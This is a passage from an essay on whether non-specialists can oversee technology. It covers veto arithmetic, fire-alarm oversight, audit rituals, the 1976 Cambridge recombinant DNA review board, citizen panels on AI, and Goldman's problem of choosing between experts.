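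Refusal is not always simple, even after a failed test. Developers often claim only that failures will be rare, and one failure does not refute a claim of fewer than one failure per 10,000 uses. The developer's engineers may also say that the test was faulty, and the director may be unable to tell whether they are right.

Finding a failure can also take great skill. Breaking a new lock, for example, requires knowing a lot about locks. But only one person needs that knowledge, and once they can open the lock, people who know nothing about locks can watch them do it.

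### Leaving the search to others

An overseer who cannot search for failures herself can make it easy for other people to report them to her. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) describes this arrangement in the US Congress, whose members supervise large agencies that know far more about their own work than the members do. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that scholars who thought Congress neglected its duty to supervise agencies, because it did so little routine inspection, were looking for the wrong kind of oversight.

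Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz compared routine inspection to a police patrol, in which Congress examines a sample of an agency's decisions to look for bad ones. In fire-alarm oversight, Congress instead gives affected people and outside groups ways to find out what an agency is doing and to complain about it, and members then look into the complaints. People who already have a reason to look for problems do most of the searching.

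Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions a year, of which 50 are seriously wrong, and a committee has time to examine 200. If it picks the 200 at random, it will find one bad decision on average. Now suppose the people affected complain about 40 of the 50 bad decisions and also lodge 160 unfounded complaints. The committee can examine all 200 complaints in the same time and find 40 bad decisions, even though four out of five complaints are unfounded.

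The example assumes that the people affected know they have been harmed and who did it. A farmer whose subsidy fails to arrive will notice within weeks, but someone who develops cancer 20 years after exposure to a chemical may never learn the cause. Alarms also work badly when the first failure is a catastrophe, because most people who could raise the alarm will do so only after the harm has happened. The bank director can expect complaints from customers after the release, but before Thursday she has to rely on employees or outside testers who are willing to contradict the safety team.

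People who raise alarms also have their own interests. If a rival company complains about every product its competitor makes, the overseer learns nothing from another complaint. She has more reason to listen to an employee who risks being fired for speaking up, or to a group that stayed silent about most earlier projects.

Scholars of Congress have disagreed about how much such oversight achieves. In *Learning from Oversight*, Lupia and McCubbins (1994) wrote that each side assumed much of what it needed to show. One side assumed that officials would use their expertise to mislead legislators, and concluded that delegating a decision meant giving it up. The other saw that legislators used oversight extensively, and assumed that this was enough to keep officials in check.

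In a later study, MacDonald and McGrath (2016) say that congressional committees spend considerable resources on monitoring agencies, despite a lingering belief that they are unwilling to do so. The two researchers add that committees and their chairs can use oversight to look good to interest groups and constituents, often by responding to alarms. This gives members a reason to respond, but it also suggests that a well-organised industry will get a response sooner than a scattered group of patients.

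### What a veto is worth

A board that learns of an alarm or a failed test still has to decide what to do. It will sometimes stop good projects by mistake, so a veto is worth having only if the harm it prevents outweighs the benefits lost.

Suppose 20% of the projects that come before a board are harmful and lose 100 each, while the other 80% are useful and gain 20 each. If the board approves everything, the average result is 0.2 × (−100) + 0.8 × 20 = −4 per project. If it refuses everything, the result is 0.

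If the board stops 70% of the harmful projects but also mistakenly blocks 20% of the useful ones, the harmful projects that get through subtract 0.2 × 0.3 × 100 = 6 on average, and the useful ones add 0.8 × 0.8 × 20 = 12.8, for a net result of +6.8. Even with these errors, the board does better than either blanket rule.

More generally, let *p* be the share of projects that are harmful, *L* the loss from a harmful project and *B* the gain from a useful one. Let *h* be the share of harmful projects that the board stops, and *u* the share of useful projects that it stops. The average result with the veto is

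−*p*(1 − *h*)*L* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *u*)*B*.

Approving everything gives −*pL* + (1 − *p*)*B*. Subtracting this from the result with the veto leaves *phL* − (1 − *p*)*uB*. The veto therefore beats approving everything when

*phL* > (1 − *p*)*uB*.

The left side is the harm averted and the right side is the benefit lost. In the example these are 14 and 3.2, and their difference, 10.8, is the gap between −4 and +6.8. To be worth having, the veto must also do better than refusing everything, so its result must be above 0.

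If the board's refusals are unrelated to harm, it stops the same share *r* of both kinds of project. The average result is then (1 − *r*) times the result of approving everything. In the example, a board that tossed a coin over each project would average −2, which is better than approving everything but worse than refusing everything. If approving everything gave a positive result, random refusals would reduce it. Either way, the board can do no better on average than if it had followed the better of the two blanket rules, approving everything or refusing everything.

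If the board wrongly stops 20% of useful projects, it needs to stop only a little more than 36% of harmful ones to beat both rules in this example. Defenders of lay vetoes therefore need to show only that non-specialists do noticeably better than chance.

The answer also depends on how common harmful projects are. The same board, stopping 70% of harmful projects and 20% of useful ones, gives these results:

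| Share of projects that are harmful | Approve everything | Refuse everything | Board with a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | +17.6 | 0 | +15.1 |
| 20% | −4 | 0 | +6.8 |
| 50% | −40 | 0 | −7 |

The board is the best choice only when between about 5% and 35% of projects are harmful. It blocks too many good projects when the share is lower and lets too many bad ones through when it is higher. A non-specialist who holds a veto may have little idea which part of the table applies to her case, and she will probably have to ask a specialist. The detection rates of 70% and 20% are also invented. Local votes on nuclear waste sites provide some evidence of whether real vetoes do as well.

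### What a veto cannot do

These calculations take the proposals as given. If every project that reaches the board is harmful, the board can do no better than refuse them all and end up with 0, because it cannot propose a better one.

Although Rosanvallon defends distrust, he worries that purely reactive politics cannot sustain a common project, and he calls the result "unpolitical". Citizens remain active, but they monitor and oppose power instead of trying to win it, and they lose sight of the problems they share. He warns that distrust can keep governments attentive but can also turn into mere denigration. In Dilmaç's summary, politicians under constant watch concentrate on avoiding mistakes and forget what they came into office to do.

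Heidenreich goes further and asks whether people who glorify counter-democratic practices have helped cause the crisis of representative democracy that those practices were supposed to address, but he offers no measurement. He also points out that opponents can form a new coalition over each issue, which makes it hard for leaders to predict what the next coalition will refuse.

A predictable veto can have the opposite effect, because people who expect a refusal may improve their proposals before submitting them. Suppose some developers drop or repair their harmful projects because they know they will face the board, and the harmful share falls from 20% to 10%. The average result for the projects that reach the board then rises from +6.8 to +11.4, even though its members are no better at spotting harm. If developers cannot predict what the board will refuse, they have little reason to repair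 harmful projects, and some may also give up on useful ones.

### Conditions for a veto to work

A developer who understands the product much better than the board does can often get a harmful project approved, but several arrangements make this harder.

The board should fix its criteria before anyone sees the results. Suppose an unsafe product has a 10% chance of passing any one of ten tests by luck, independently of the others. If the developer may choose afterwards which test counts, the chance that it has at least one pass to report is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%. The director can insist on choosing one test in advance without understanding any of them, though she will need advice on which to choose. A US research project summarised on Grantome sought to develop "contestable" criteria for judging whether technologies support democracy. People can argue about such criteria, but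 they should finish before the results come in.

Someone must also bear the burden of proof, because a board will often be unable to decide. The board will refuse doubtful projects if the proposer has to show that they are safe, and approve them if opponents have to show that they are harmful. In the example with 20% harmful projects, refusing all doubtful projects gives 0 and approving them all gives −4. With only 2% harmful projects, approving them all gives +17.6, so putting the burden on the proposer would forgo a large gain.

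When the possible harm is large, another reason to put the burden of proof on the developer is that it holds most of the records. If opponents have to prove harm, the developer gains by withholding records, but if the developer has to prove safety, missing records count against it.

The board also needs information from someone who does not depend on the developer. Suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of harmful projects. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 9% of harmful projects will get past both. But a second reviewer who reads only the first one's report may well repeat its mistakes and add little new information.

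A board can get independent information by having experts question one another's claims in front of it. Sclove describes a US citizen panel whose organisers had to leave out the joint cross-examination of all the expert witnesses, because they had no budget for fees and most of the experts would not commit to a second day. He thought the process worked reasonably well without it, but regretted that lay members could not play the experts off against each other. He put the cost of such a panel at roughly $300,000 to $500,000, which he considered trivial next to what is at stake in major technology decisions.

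Finally, a refusal works only if people can't get around it. Suppose the board in the example stops 70% of harmful projects at each hearing, and a developer may resubmit an unchanged project until the board approves it. If the board's errors at each hearing are independent, a harmful project has a 1 − 0.7<sup>3</sup>, or about 66%, chance of approval within three hearings. The average result falls from +6.8 to about +2.7. With five attempts, it falls to about −0.6, and the board would do better to refuse everything. Boards can prevent this by accepting a new application only if something relevant has changed. A manager can also get around a refusal if the product can be released while the board's objection is still under review.

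### Checks that only reassure

Some checks meet none of these conditions, and an empty check can be worse than none. If people know that nobody has examined the projects, they may reject them all, which gives a result of 0 in the example. If they trust a ceremonial inspection and accept every project, the result is −4.

The British accounting scholar Michael Power made a broader version of this argument in *The Audit Society* (1997). He described how auditing had spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, universities and other public services. Auditors often lacked the time or knowledge to judge the work itself, so they examined the organisation's own systems for controlling it. An auditor may confirm that a hospital has a complaints procedure and that its staff complete the right forms, yet learn little about how well the hospital treats patients. Organisations respond by producing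 more records that auditors can check. Power called these practices "rituals of verification" and thought they could comfort people without giving them much knowledge.

This is a serious problem for the claim that non-specialists can control a technology by verifying things about it. If overseers mostly check what is easiest to verify, such as dates and signatures, developers have a reason to perfect their paperwork and may neglect what it is supposed to describe. But Power's book interprets institutions more than it measures them, and it does not establish what share of audits are empty.

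Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, reached a similar conclusion about officials who check an algorithm's recommendations. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms in government decisions. In one common arrangement, an official sees the algorithm's recommendation and makes the final decision to accept or reject it. Green reviewed research suggesting that people are generally unable to do this job. They tend to follow bad recommendations, and when they override the algorithm, they often do so in the wrong cases.

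In terms of the veto example, *h* is then not much higher than *u*, so the official's refusals are worth very little. Green argued that the policies also make matters worse, because an agency can more easily defend a faulty algorithm when a human is involved. If something goes wrong, the agency can blame the official who failed to catch it.

Green proposed that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show with evidence that any human oversight it relies on actually works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after the justification was approved. This would put the burden of proof on the agency and allow an algorithm to be refused before it was used. Green's criticism of human oversight therefore applies mainly to a clerk who must accept or reject recommendations all day, and less to a body that decides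 once, with time to hear evidence, whether to use the algorithm.

Such a body may still be fooled, as Power's auditors were. But an overseer who does not understand the technology can still test an auditor. She can ask a specialist independent of the auditor to plant ten faults in a set of files, then count how many the auditor finds. If he finds only two, she knows his approval is worth little. She does have to trust the specialist to choose realistic faults.

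Brown, in *Can Technologies Represent Their Publics*, gives a more political answer. He thinks citizens can safely leave technical experts considerable discretion as long as lay people take part, the public scrutinises the experts' performance, and formal procedures authorise the experts and hold them to account. This arrangement does not depend on any single check, but several checks can fail together, especially if all of them rely on records that the experts supply.

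Recent research on Congress suggests that oversight can be partly for show and still have an effect. In *Keeping tabs on the executive*, Selin (2023) describes congressional oversight as a series of actions that serve as both symbol and signal. This exploratory study suggests that Congress oversees the executive branch much more often, and in more ways, than earlier scholars thought. But the frequency of oversight is poor evidence of its quality, because symbolic hearings count too.

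Feinstein's *Congress in the Administrative State* offers more direct support, concluding that oversight significantly affects how agencies behave, even though Congress is poorly designed to provide it. Most members of Congress could not do the work of the agencies they question, so this finding counts against the view that outsiders' reviews are always ineffective. But Congress also writes the agencies' laws and controls their budgets, so officials have a strong reason to respond even to a badly informed question. A change in an agency's behaviour is also not necessarily an improvement, since officials may sometimes give way to a member who is wrong.

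## The case that lay people can learn enough

A veto is worth little unless the people who hold it can learn enough to refuse the right things. John Dewey thought they could. In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), he accepted much of what Lippmann had said about how little voters knew, but he did not conclude that they should leave the judging to insiders.

In Dewey's example of the pinching shoe, the shoemaker has to ask the wearer where it hurts. Dewey thought that experts who stopped asking would lose touch with common interests and develop interests of their own. In his view, the public only had to judge what experts' findings meant for their shared concerns, not do the research themselves, and they would get better at judging if public debate improved.

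He was vague about how to improve it. The shoe is also an easy case, because the wearer already has it on. When a university plans a laboratory that might release a new disease, the neighbours have not yet felt any harm. They have to learn about the danger from other people, including the ones who want to build the laboratory. In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked a group of residents to do this.

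### A city reviews its biologists

In recombinant DNA research, biologists join pieces of DNA from different organisms and put the result into a host, often the gut bacterium *E. coli*, which copies it as it multiplies. Some biologists feared that an altered bacterium might escape and spread a new disease. In 1974 many molecular biologists agreed to put off certain experiments, and in June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most American biomedical research, issued guidelines for this research.

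The guidelines ranked experiments by the physical containment they needed, from P1 to P4. A P3 laboratory had controlled access and low air pressure so that air flowed inwards, while a P4 laboratory added airlocks, showers and changes of clothing. They also set levels of biological containment. At the EK2 level, researchers had to use a weakened strain of *E. coli* that would rarely survive outside the laboratory.

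Harvard wanted a P3 laboratory and, according to *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025), announced a public meeting about it in a local newspaper's classified advertisements without mentioning recombinant DNA. Few people came. But several Harvard biologists opposed the laboratory, and worried scientists invited a city councillor to watch an internal review. A local weekly then ran a cover story, which one of the mayor's secretaries noticed. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard to solve the city's parking problem, was happy to call hearings.

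The council met on 23 June and 7 July in front of overflow crowds. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976) records that it voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments and decided to set up a review board. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, complained that Harvard had arranged the list of speakers on both sides. It also wanted a wider ban, because the moratorium did not cover experiments that the NIH rated less dangerous. The council later extended the moratorium, which lasted about seven months in all.

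James Sullivan, the city manager, had to choose the board's members. Some people advised him to mix supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, but he expected the partisans to spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. Others wanted biologists and geneticists because the subject was so complex. In his letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976), Sullivan replied that the issue had reached the council only because scientists disagreed about the hazards. He said it would be extremely hard to find knowledgeable scientists who had not already made up their minds, and that those who wanted to do the experiments had an interest in the answer. He therefore treated the dispute among experts as a reason not to let them settle the question, although people usually treat such disputes as a sign that a question is too hard for amateurs.

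He appointed residents from different walks of life, including a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board, a structural engineer, a public health nurse and a businessman who had been mayor. None were specialists in molecular biology, but some knew a good deal about neighbouring subjects. Two were doctors, one of them certified in infectious diseases. One member, the Tufts University sociologist Sheldon Krimsky, was sympathetic to Science for the People.

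The members had to answer one narrow question, whether P3 research might harm public health in the city. They could ask for laboratory plans and reports from the universities' own safety committees, and could hire consultants if Sullivan approved. Park and Thacher (1977) say in *Dealing With Experts* that the board heard 75 hours of testimony over four months, from NIH officials, famous advocates of the research, laboratory technicians and members of Science for the People. Park and Thacher wrote for that group's magazine and were openly partisan, but they give the fullest early account of how the board worked. The original chairman, who was also the city's acting health commissioner, gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest. The eight remaining voting members all helped decide which issues were still unresolved.

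The board also visited MIT, where the biologist Phillip Sharp hosted its members and explained what the researchers planned to do, according to *From Controversy to Cure*. But the board saw itself as a citizens' court, Scheffler writes, and wanted the scientists to prove "beyond all reasonable doubt" that the research was safe for the city.

Krimsky's comments, which Park and Thacher printed, give some idea of what the members learned. He thought that many claims of safety rested on analogies, deductions from evolutionary theory or extreme extrapolation from limited data. Some members doubted that the results of tests under ideal conditions would hold up in a working laboratory. A person can notice these weaknesses without being able to splice a gene. She has to keep asking experts how they know what they claim, and to recognise when they answer with an argument instead of a measurement.

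In December the board recommended that P3 research should go ahead, under stricter rules than the NIH's. The Economist's *One city's concern* reported that the members had concluded that neither the risks nor the advantages were properly known. In February 1977 the council voted 9–0 for the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977), which built on the board's proposals and added several requirements to the federal guidelines:

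- Each institution had to write a safety manual and train all its laboratory staff.
- Its biohazards committee had to include technicians and at least one member of the community with no ties to the institution.
- All P3 experiments had to use biological containment of at least EK2.
- Laboratories had to check the purity of their host strains and test the new organisms for resistance to common antibiotics.
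- They had to try to find out whether organisms were surviving in their workers' bodies, and report unusual illnesses to the city.

The ordinance also created a city biohazards committee to review proposals and visit laboratories, banned experiments that needed more containment than P3 with EK2, and let the city fine violators $200 a day or close the laboratory. The board also wanted two changes that only the federal government could make. It wanted the guidelines to cover private industry, and a national registry of people who worked with recombinant DNA, so that researchers could look for diseases that take years to appear.

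Scientists on both sides praised the work. Dalton reported in *DNA, Eventually* that George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, thought the board had educated itself very successfully. Matthew Meselson, who supported the research, was also impressed, though he thought the EK2 rule was strict enough for P4 experiments. Some biologists liked the rules less once they had to follow them. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, complained to the provost that the city was forbidding work the NIH allowed.

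### What Cambridge proves

The board shows that a group of mostly lay people can study a hard subject for four months and reach a decision that specialists on both sides respect. None of the members could have designed the experiments, yet they found weak points in the case for doing them. This counts against the view that checking a technology takes nearly as much understanding as directing it.

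But the board could start from the NIH guidelines, which specialists had already drafted. Dalton reports that the board took its extra rules from other groups' reports, and that the EK2 requirement came from a University of Michigan study. Daniel Hayes, the former mayor who became the board's chairman, said members feared that scientists might later move some P4 experiments down to P3 laboratories. He thought the weakened strain would add one more precaution "at not much trouble to the researcher". Judging whether a proposed precaution is worth the trouble is much easier than devising one.

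The board also had unusually good help, because some of the objections came from Harvard biologists who understood the work and could point out where the official case was weak. Park and Thacher list this opposition among the main reasons for the board's critical approach. If every biologist in Cambridge had supported the laboratory, the same eight people might have heard 75 hours of testimony and found little to question.

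It is harder to say whether the decision was good. A Cambridge Day article (2026) for the fiftieth anniversary of the hearings reports no known public health crisis linked to recombinant DNA anywhere. That suggests the board was right to let the research continue and the councillors who wanted a ban were wrong. But places without Cambridge's extra rules also had no known crisis, so the rules may have prevented nothing. They could still have been a sensible precaution in 1977, when nobody knew whether a crisis would follow.

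Feldman and Lowe (2008) argue in *Consensus from Controversy* that the ordinance's restrictive rules created a business-friendly environment and helped to anchor the biotechnology industry in the city, which its critics had not expected. Scheffler's account of two companies gives this some support. The Swiss firm Biogen chose Cambridge in 1980 partly because the battle over regulation there had ended, while nobody knew what neighbouring towns would do. The Genetics Institute tried Somerville next door, which had no rules, but gave up on the site after meeting 200 unconvinced residents at a hearing. However, Biogen's American advisers mainly wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, an advantage Cambridge had without the ordinance.

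Scheffler also describes how the city's oversight later lapsed. By 1979 its biohazards committee had lost so many members that the chair expected it would be unable to enforce anything. When Biogen wrote to the city in 1980, it emerged that a 1978 ordinance had repealed the recombinant DNA rules by mistake. The company then helped the city write new ones, which passed in 1981. Although Cambridge had taught eight people a great deal about one decision, the city apparently did not notice for about two years that it had repealed its rules.

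### Farmers and patients

The Cambridge board mostly judged what specialists told it. Dewey had made the stronger claim that lay people also know things specialists need to hear. Two well-known studies describe cases in which they did.

The sociologist Brian Wynne studied the Cumbrian sheep farmers whose dealings with government scientists Moore describes. In May 1986, rain brought down radioactive caesium from Chernobyl on the hills of northern England. The government at first said there was nothing to worry about. In June it restricted the movement and slaughter of sheep, expecting to lift the restrictions after three weeks. Its scientists assumed that the caesium would soon bind to the soil, as it does in clay. But in the acid, peaty soil of the hills, plants kept absorbing the caesium and sheep kept eating the plants. The last restrictions in Cumbria ended only in 2012.

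The farmers knew about sheep, though they knew no more than the scientists about the chemistry of caesium. In one experiment, scientists spread bentonite, a clay mineral, on some plots to see whether it would keep caesium out of the grass, and fenced sheep in to compare the plots. The farmers warned that hill sheep are used to roaming and would lose condition in a pen, which would spoil the comparison. According to Wynne, the scientists ignored this and later abandoned the experiment for much the reason the farmers had given.

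Steven Epstein's *Impure Science* (1996) describes how AIDS activists in the United States changed the way researchers tested drugs. Many trials in the 1980s admitted only patients who took no other medicines, and gave some of them a placebo. These rules made the results easier to interpret if patients followed them, but the patients were dying and many did not. Some had their pills analysed to see whether they were getting the drug, shared them with other participants or secretly took something else. Trials that looked rigorous could therefore produce bad data, and the activists knew this because their friends were in the trials.

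AIDS activists argued that trials should admit a wider range of patients and let them take other necessary medicines. Some statisticians shared their doubts about overly restrictive trials and supported them. The activists, many of whom had no scientific training, read journals, went to conferences and taught one another the vocabulary of immunology until researchers took them seriously. They won seats on the committees that planned federally funded trials. Doctors and patients also set up trials in ordinary clinics, and in 1989 the Food and Drug Administration used data from such trials to approve an inhaled drug against a pneumonia that killed many people with AIDS.

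The activists' later record was more mixed. They had pressed for quick approval of new drugs, but by 1994 one prominent group was asking the government to demand more evidence before approving the next drug, which infuriated other activists. Both sides included patients, so neither could claim to speak for patients on that basis alone.

### Experts without certificates

Harry Collins and Robert Evans think these stories are true but that people have drawn the wrong lesson from them. Evans and Plows explain in *Discriminating Citizens* that the farmers and activists were not typical members of the public. They were small groups with special experience that scientists had failed to recognise. On this reading, a degree is a poor test of who is an expert, but the Cumbrian farmers' case gives no reason to consult people who lack relevant experience.

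Evans and Plows describe several levels of knowledge. A person may start with facts that would fit on a beer mat, move on to popular accounts and then read the original research, all without meeting a researcher. A further level, interactional expertise, comes only from spending time with the people who do the work, because much of what they know, such as which results they privately distrust, never appears in print.

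Collins tested the idea on himself. Since the 1970s he had studied physicists who look for gravitational waves, although he could not do their work. In an experiment that *Nature* reported in 2006, he and a physicist answered the same technical questions in writing, and nine specialists tried to tell which of them was the physicist. Seven were unsure, and the other two picked Collins. The result is impressive, but it is discouraging for anyone planning a citizen panel, because Collins had spent some thirty years around the physicists and the Cambridge board had four months.

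According to Evans and Plows, citizens can still make some judgements, even at the lower levels. They can notice that a witness has contradicted himself or stands to gain from the answer, just as most people recognise an offer that is too good to be true. Krimsky's comments suggest that the Cambridge board relied heavily on this sort of judgement. It is not very reliable, though. Evans and Plows cite the belief that the MMR vaccine is dangerous as a technical conclusion that people can reach this way. Large studies have found no link between the vaccine and autism, the danger that frightened most parents.

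Collins and Evans therefore limit what lay people should decide. They divide a decision about technology into a technical phase, for trying to establish reliable knowledge, and a political phase, for deciding what to do. Anyone with relevant expertise belongs in the technical phase, with or without formal credentials. Other citizens join in the political phase, where experts have one vote each like everyone else. For example, whether a weakened strain of *E. coli* can survive in a sewer would be a technical question, and whether the city should accept the remaining risk would be a political one.

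Wynne and the Harvard scholar Sheila Jasanoff objected that somebody first has to decide what the technical question is, and that this choice is already political. In Cambridge, for example, Sullivan told the board to consider public health, so it set aside what people might eventually do with genetic engineering. The board mentioned the "philosophical issues" in its report but said they went beyond its task. A panel with a different task might have spent most of its 75 hours on them.

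The two phases overlap, as the objection shows, but the distinction is still useful. The EK2 rule rested partly on a technical claim about how rarely the strain survives, which the board took from specialists. It also rested on a judgment about how much inconvenience a small extra margin of safety was worth, which eight residents were entitled to make. Their position would have been much weaker if they had tried to estimate the survival rate themselves.

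### Who chooses the witnesses?

People who start out knowing little about a subject learn it from whatever the organisers give them. An article from the Hoover Institution, an American think tank, criticises a panel on genetically engineered crops for this reason. Researchers at North Carolina State University used National Science Foundation money to convene about 15 previously uninformed citizens, who recommended tighter regulation and compulsory labels on food from the crops. The article calls both proposals unwarranted and contrary to expert advice. It argues that non-experts are too easily swayed by their own prejudices and by the materials and advocates chosen for them, and it compares consulting them to leaving the cardiologist's office and asking a waitress whether to have the operation.

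The comparison is unfair to the panel, whose members had heard from experts before they answered. The article's main evidence that something went wrong with the panel is the panel's conclusion. The article does not show that other witnesses would have changed the verdict. Labelling is also partly a question of what shoppers want to know, and the article acknowledges that public opinion can play a critical role where science has no right answer.

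The general worry is still a good one, and the selection of participants adds to it. In 2003 the British government sponsored a public debate called "GM Nation?" about whether farmers should grow genetically modified crops commercially. Evans and Plows report that people who chose to attend made up most of the audience at some 670 public meetings. The organisers also recruited 77 people to match the population and put them in ten discussion groups, and their views differed from those of the people who had chosen to attend. According to the Hoover article, campaigners may have orchestrated as many as 79% of the 37,000 questionnaires returned. The meetings and questionnaires alone would have given a misleading picture of what the rest of the country thought.

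The political scientists James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson (2003) tested whether discussion protects people from a slanted presentation. Participants read an article about limiting money in election campaigns that presented the issue as either free speech or special interests, and which version they read shifted their opinions. The effect persisted when they then talked only with people who had read the same article, but disappeared when they talked in groups that included readers of both. Druckman (2004) found something similar with problems like the one about the unusual flu, where the wording usually changes people's choices.

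These experiments were short, and the participants had no decision to make. They suggest that framing can change a verdict, but much less so when people also encounter the competing frame. However, if the organisers leave out an important objection and no panel member thinks of it, even a long discussion among people with mixed views will not make up for the omission.

Panels can reduce this danger by letting members choose some of the witnesses. In the Danish consensus conference, the model for many later panels, about 15 lay people spend two weekends preparing. They write their own questions and have the final say over which experts to call. They then question the experts in public for a day or more and write the report themselves. The experts may correct only factual errors. Sclove credits such conferences with influencing the Danish parliament, which went on to prohibit the irradiation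 of food except for dry spices. But the staff still write the first briefing, and members can hardly request experts they don't know about.

### Citizen panels on AI

The most informative panels on AI have asked lay people to weigh trade-offs. In 2019, two British citizens' juries, in Manchester and Coventry, considered how much accuracy to give up for an AI system that can explain its decisions. Each jury had 18 members and met for five days. Van der Veer and colleagues (2021) report that jurors preferred accuracy when a system was diagnosing a stroke or matching kidneys to patients. When it was screening job applicants or helping to decide how to treat offenders, they thought an explanation was at least as important. The jurors could draw this sensible distinction without knowing how a neural network works. Britain's data protection regulator drew on the juries when it wrote guidance on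 explaining AI decisions, but it was free to ignore them.

Some panels have considered broader questions, with less obvious effects. When British ministers hosted a summit on AI safety in November 2023, the campaign group Connected by Data recruited 11 members of the public to follow a series of public events alongside it. The panel did not take part in the summit itself. Its members spent several days listening to and questioning speakers, then wrote recommendations that included a continuing role for citizens.

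Belgium went further while it held the presidency of the Council of the European Union. It chose 60 residents by lot, who met for three weekends between February and April 2024 and produced nine messages for policymakers. Even at eight hours a day, they had only 48 hours to cover AI, a far wider subject than one kind of laboratory. They also met too late to have much influence on the EU's AI Act, the most important AI law in Europe, because negotiators had reached a political agreement on it in December 2023, two months before the panel's first meeting.

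Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy, argues that public involvement has to start early because a complex technology is very hard to redirect once people use it widely. He adds that either nobody is an expert on the future of an emerging technology or everybody is. The second claim goes too far. A biologist in 1976 could not foresee the biotechnology industry, but she knew much more than the mayor about whether *E. coli* would survive in a drain.

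Taiwan came closer to turning a panel's advice into law. In March 2024 its digital ministry convened about 450 randomly selected people in small online groups to discuss false and misleading content, including the faked celebrity videos that fraudsters were using in advertisements. Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, credits the participants with shaping a law that passed that July and made large platforms verify their advertisers. Tang organised the exercise and is therefore not a neutral judge of it. The subject also suited a lay panel, because people who have seen the advertisements, or lost money to them, know the problem from experience.

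AI companies have run larger exercises. In 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab gathered about 1,500 people from four countries to discuss chatbots. In another exercise, whose results were published in 2025, nearly 900 people from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey discussed AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for their users. Participants were willing to let an agent remember earlier conversations if it was open about doing so and the user stayed in control. In 2025 the Stanford lab also announced a forum on agents with several companies, including Cohere, Meta, Oracle and PayPal. The organizers of these exercises take it for granted that the companies will build agents, and ask how the agents should behave. The companies may find the answers useful, but they did not promise to follow them.

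Like these panels, the Cambridge board could only advise, but it had leverage they lacked. The city council had stopped the research while the board was learning, which showed it was willing to say no and gave Harvard and MIT a strong reason to send their best witnesses and answer every question. The council could also turn the board's advice into an ordinance and close a laboratory that broke it.

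A panel on frontier models would also find it harder to learn what it needed. Cambridge's residents could study published guidelines, visit the laboratories and hear from professors who publicly opposed their own university. Much of the comparable information about a frontier model is inside the company that trained it. A panel could spend 75 hours on the bank director's ninety-page report and still not learn about a discarded test, unless the company had to disclose it or an employee chose to reveal it. Cambridge Day reported that the city held a town hall meeting on AI in 2025, but residents at such a meeting cannot compel a company to hand over its records.

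## Can a non-specialist tell which expert to believe?

Most lay oversight works through advisers. A minister has a chief scientist, a citizen panel has witnesses, and a bank director can hire consultants. Suppose the director hires two. One says the safety team's tests measure the danger well, and the other says they miss the most dangerous uses. If she can choose between them no better than chance, the argument for guardianship, or leaving such decisions to experts, nearly succeeds, because her checks and her veto will depend on which adviser she happens to follow. A panel that studies for months will have much the same problem.

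Plato raised the problem in the *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from an impostor. In 1985 the philosopher John Hardwig argued that a layperson who relies on an expert always does so blindly, because she lacks the expert's reasons. Alvin Goldman replied in *Experts* (2001) that she may still have her own reasons to think one expert's reasons are better than another's. He assumed that she has no time to become an expert, which also rules out the years it takes to acquire interactional expertise.

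### Goldman's five clues

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use to choose between two experts. He finds something wrong with each of them.

The director can listen to the consultants' arguments. Many of their claims will be what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that only specialists can tell whether they are true. She cannot judge, for example, whether a set of chemistry questions would reveal a model's ability to help a poisoner. But she can notice that one consultant answers every objection while the other answers none, and Goldman thinks this is some evidence of who knows more. It is weak evidence, because a well-coached witness can also answer quickly and smoothly. The legal scholar Scott Brewer, whom Goldman cites, warns that a confident manner is least informative where people pay well for it, as they do in court.

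She can also ask whether other experts agree, though this helps only under conditions discussed below. Or she can check the two consultants' credentials and what other specialists think of them. Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, since a university gives degrees to people who have mastered what its professors consider fundamental. If the professors are wrong, their students will have excellent credentials and the same mistaken beliefs.

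Evidence about experts' interests is often the easiest to get. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published economic analyses of new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of analyses sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. This does not prove that the companies' analysts were wrong, since a company may choose to sponsor studies of its more promising drugs. Evidence about interests also helps less when both experts have them, and hardly at all when a whole field shares a bias. For example, researchers in a field that competes with neighbouring fields for money may all exaggerate how strong their evidence is, and an outsider will struggle to notice.

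Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. Nobody without training can work out today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day can see whether there is one. A novice who sees an astronomer get many such predictions right can conclude that the astronomer knows something, without learning any astronomy. The novice can then give some credence to people the astronomer trained or vouches for.

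Track records are often unavailable. Goldman points out that a juror cannot leave the courtroom to investigate how often each witness has been right before. The director could at least ask both consultants what they predicted about the company's previous model. But a consultant who warns of a rare disaster may be right even if no disaster has happened yet.

Goldman calls his conclusion "a cause for neither elation nor gloom". A later article in the same debate, *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, is more pessimistic. It agrees that novices have little hope of settling the disputed question themselves, but doubts that they will reliably reach better-justified beliefs by judging the experts instead.

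### When a second opinion adds something

Suppose the director has no idea whether the tests are sound, so she puts the chance that they are at 50%. Each consultant she might hire gives the right answer 80% of the time, so he is four times as likely to call the tests sound if they are sound (80%) as if they are flawed (20%). If he calls them sound, her odds rise from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 80%.

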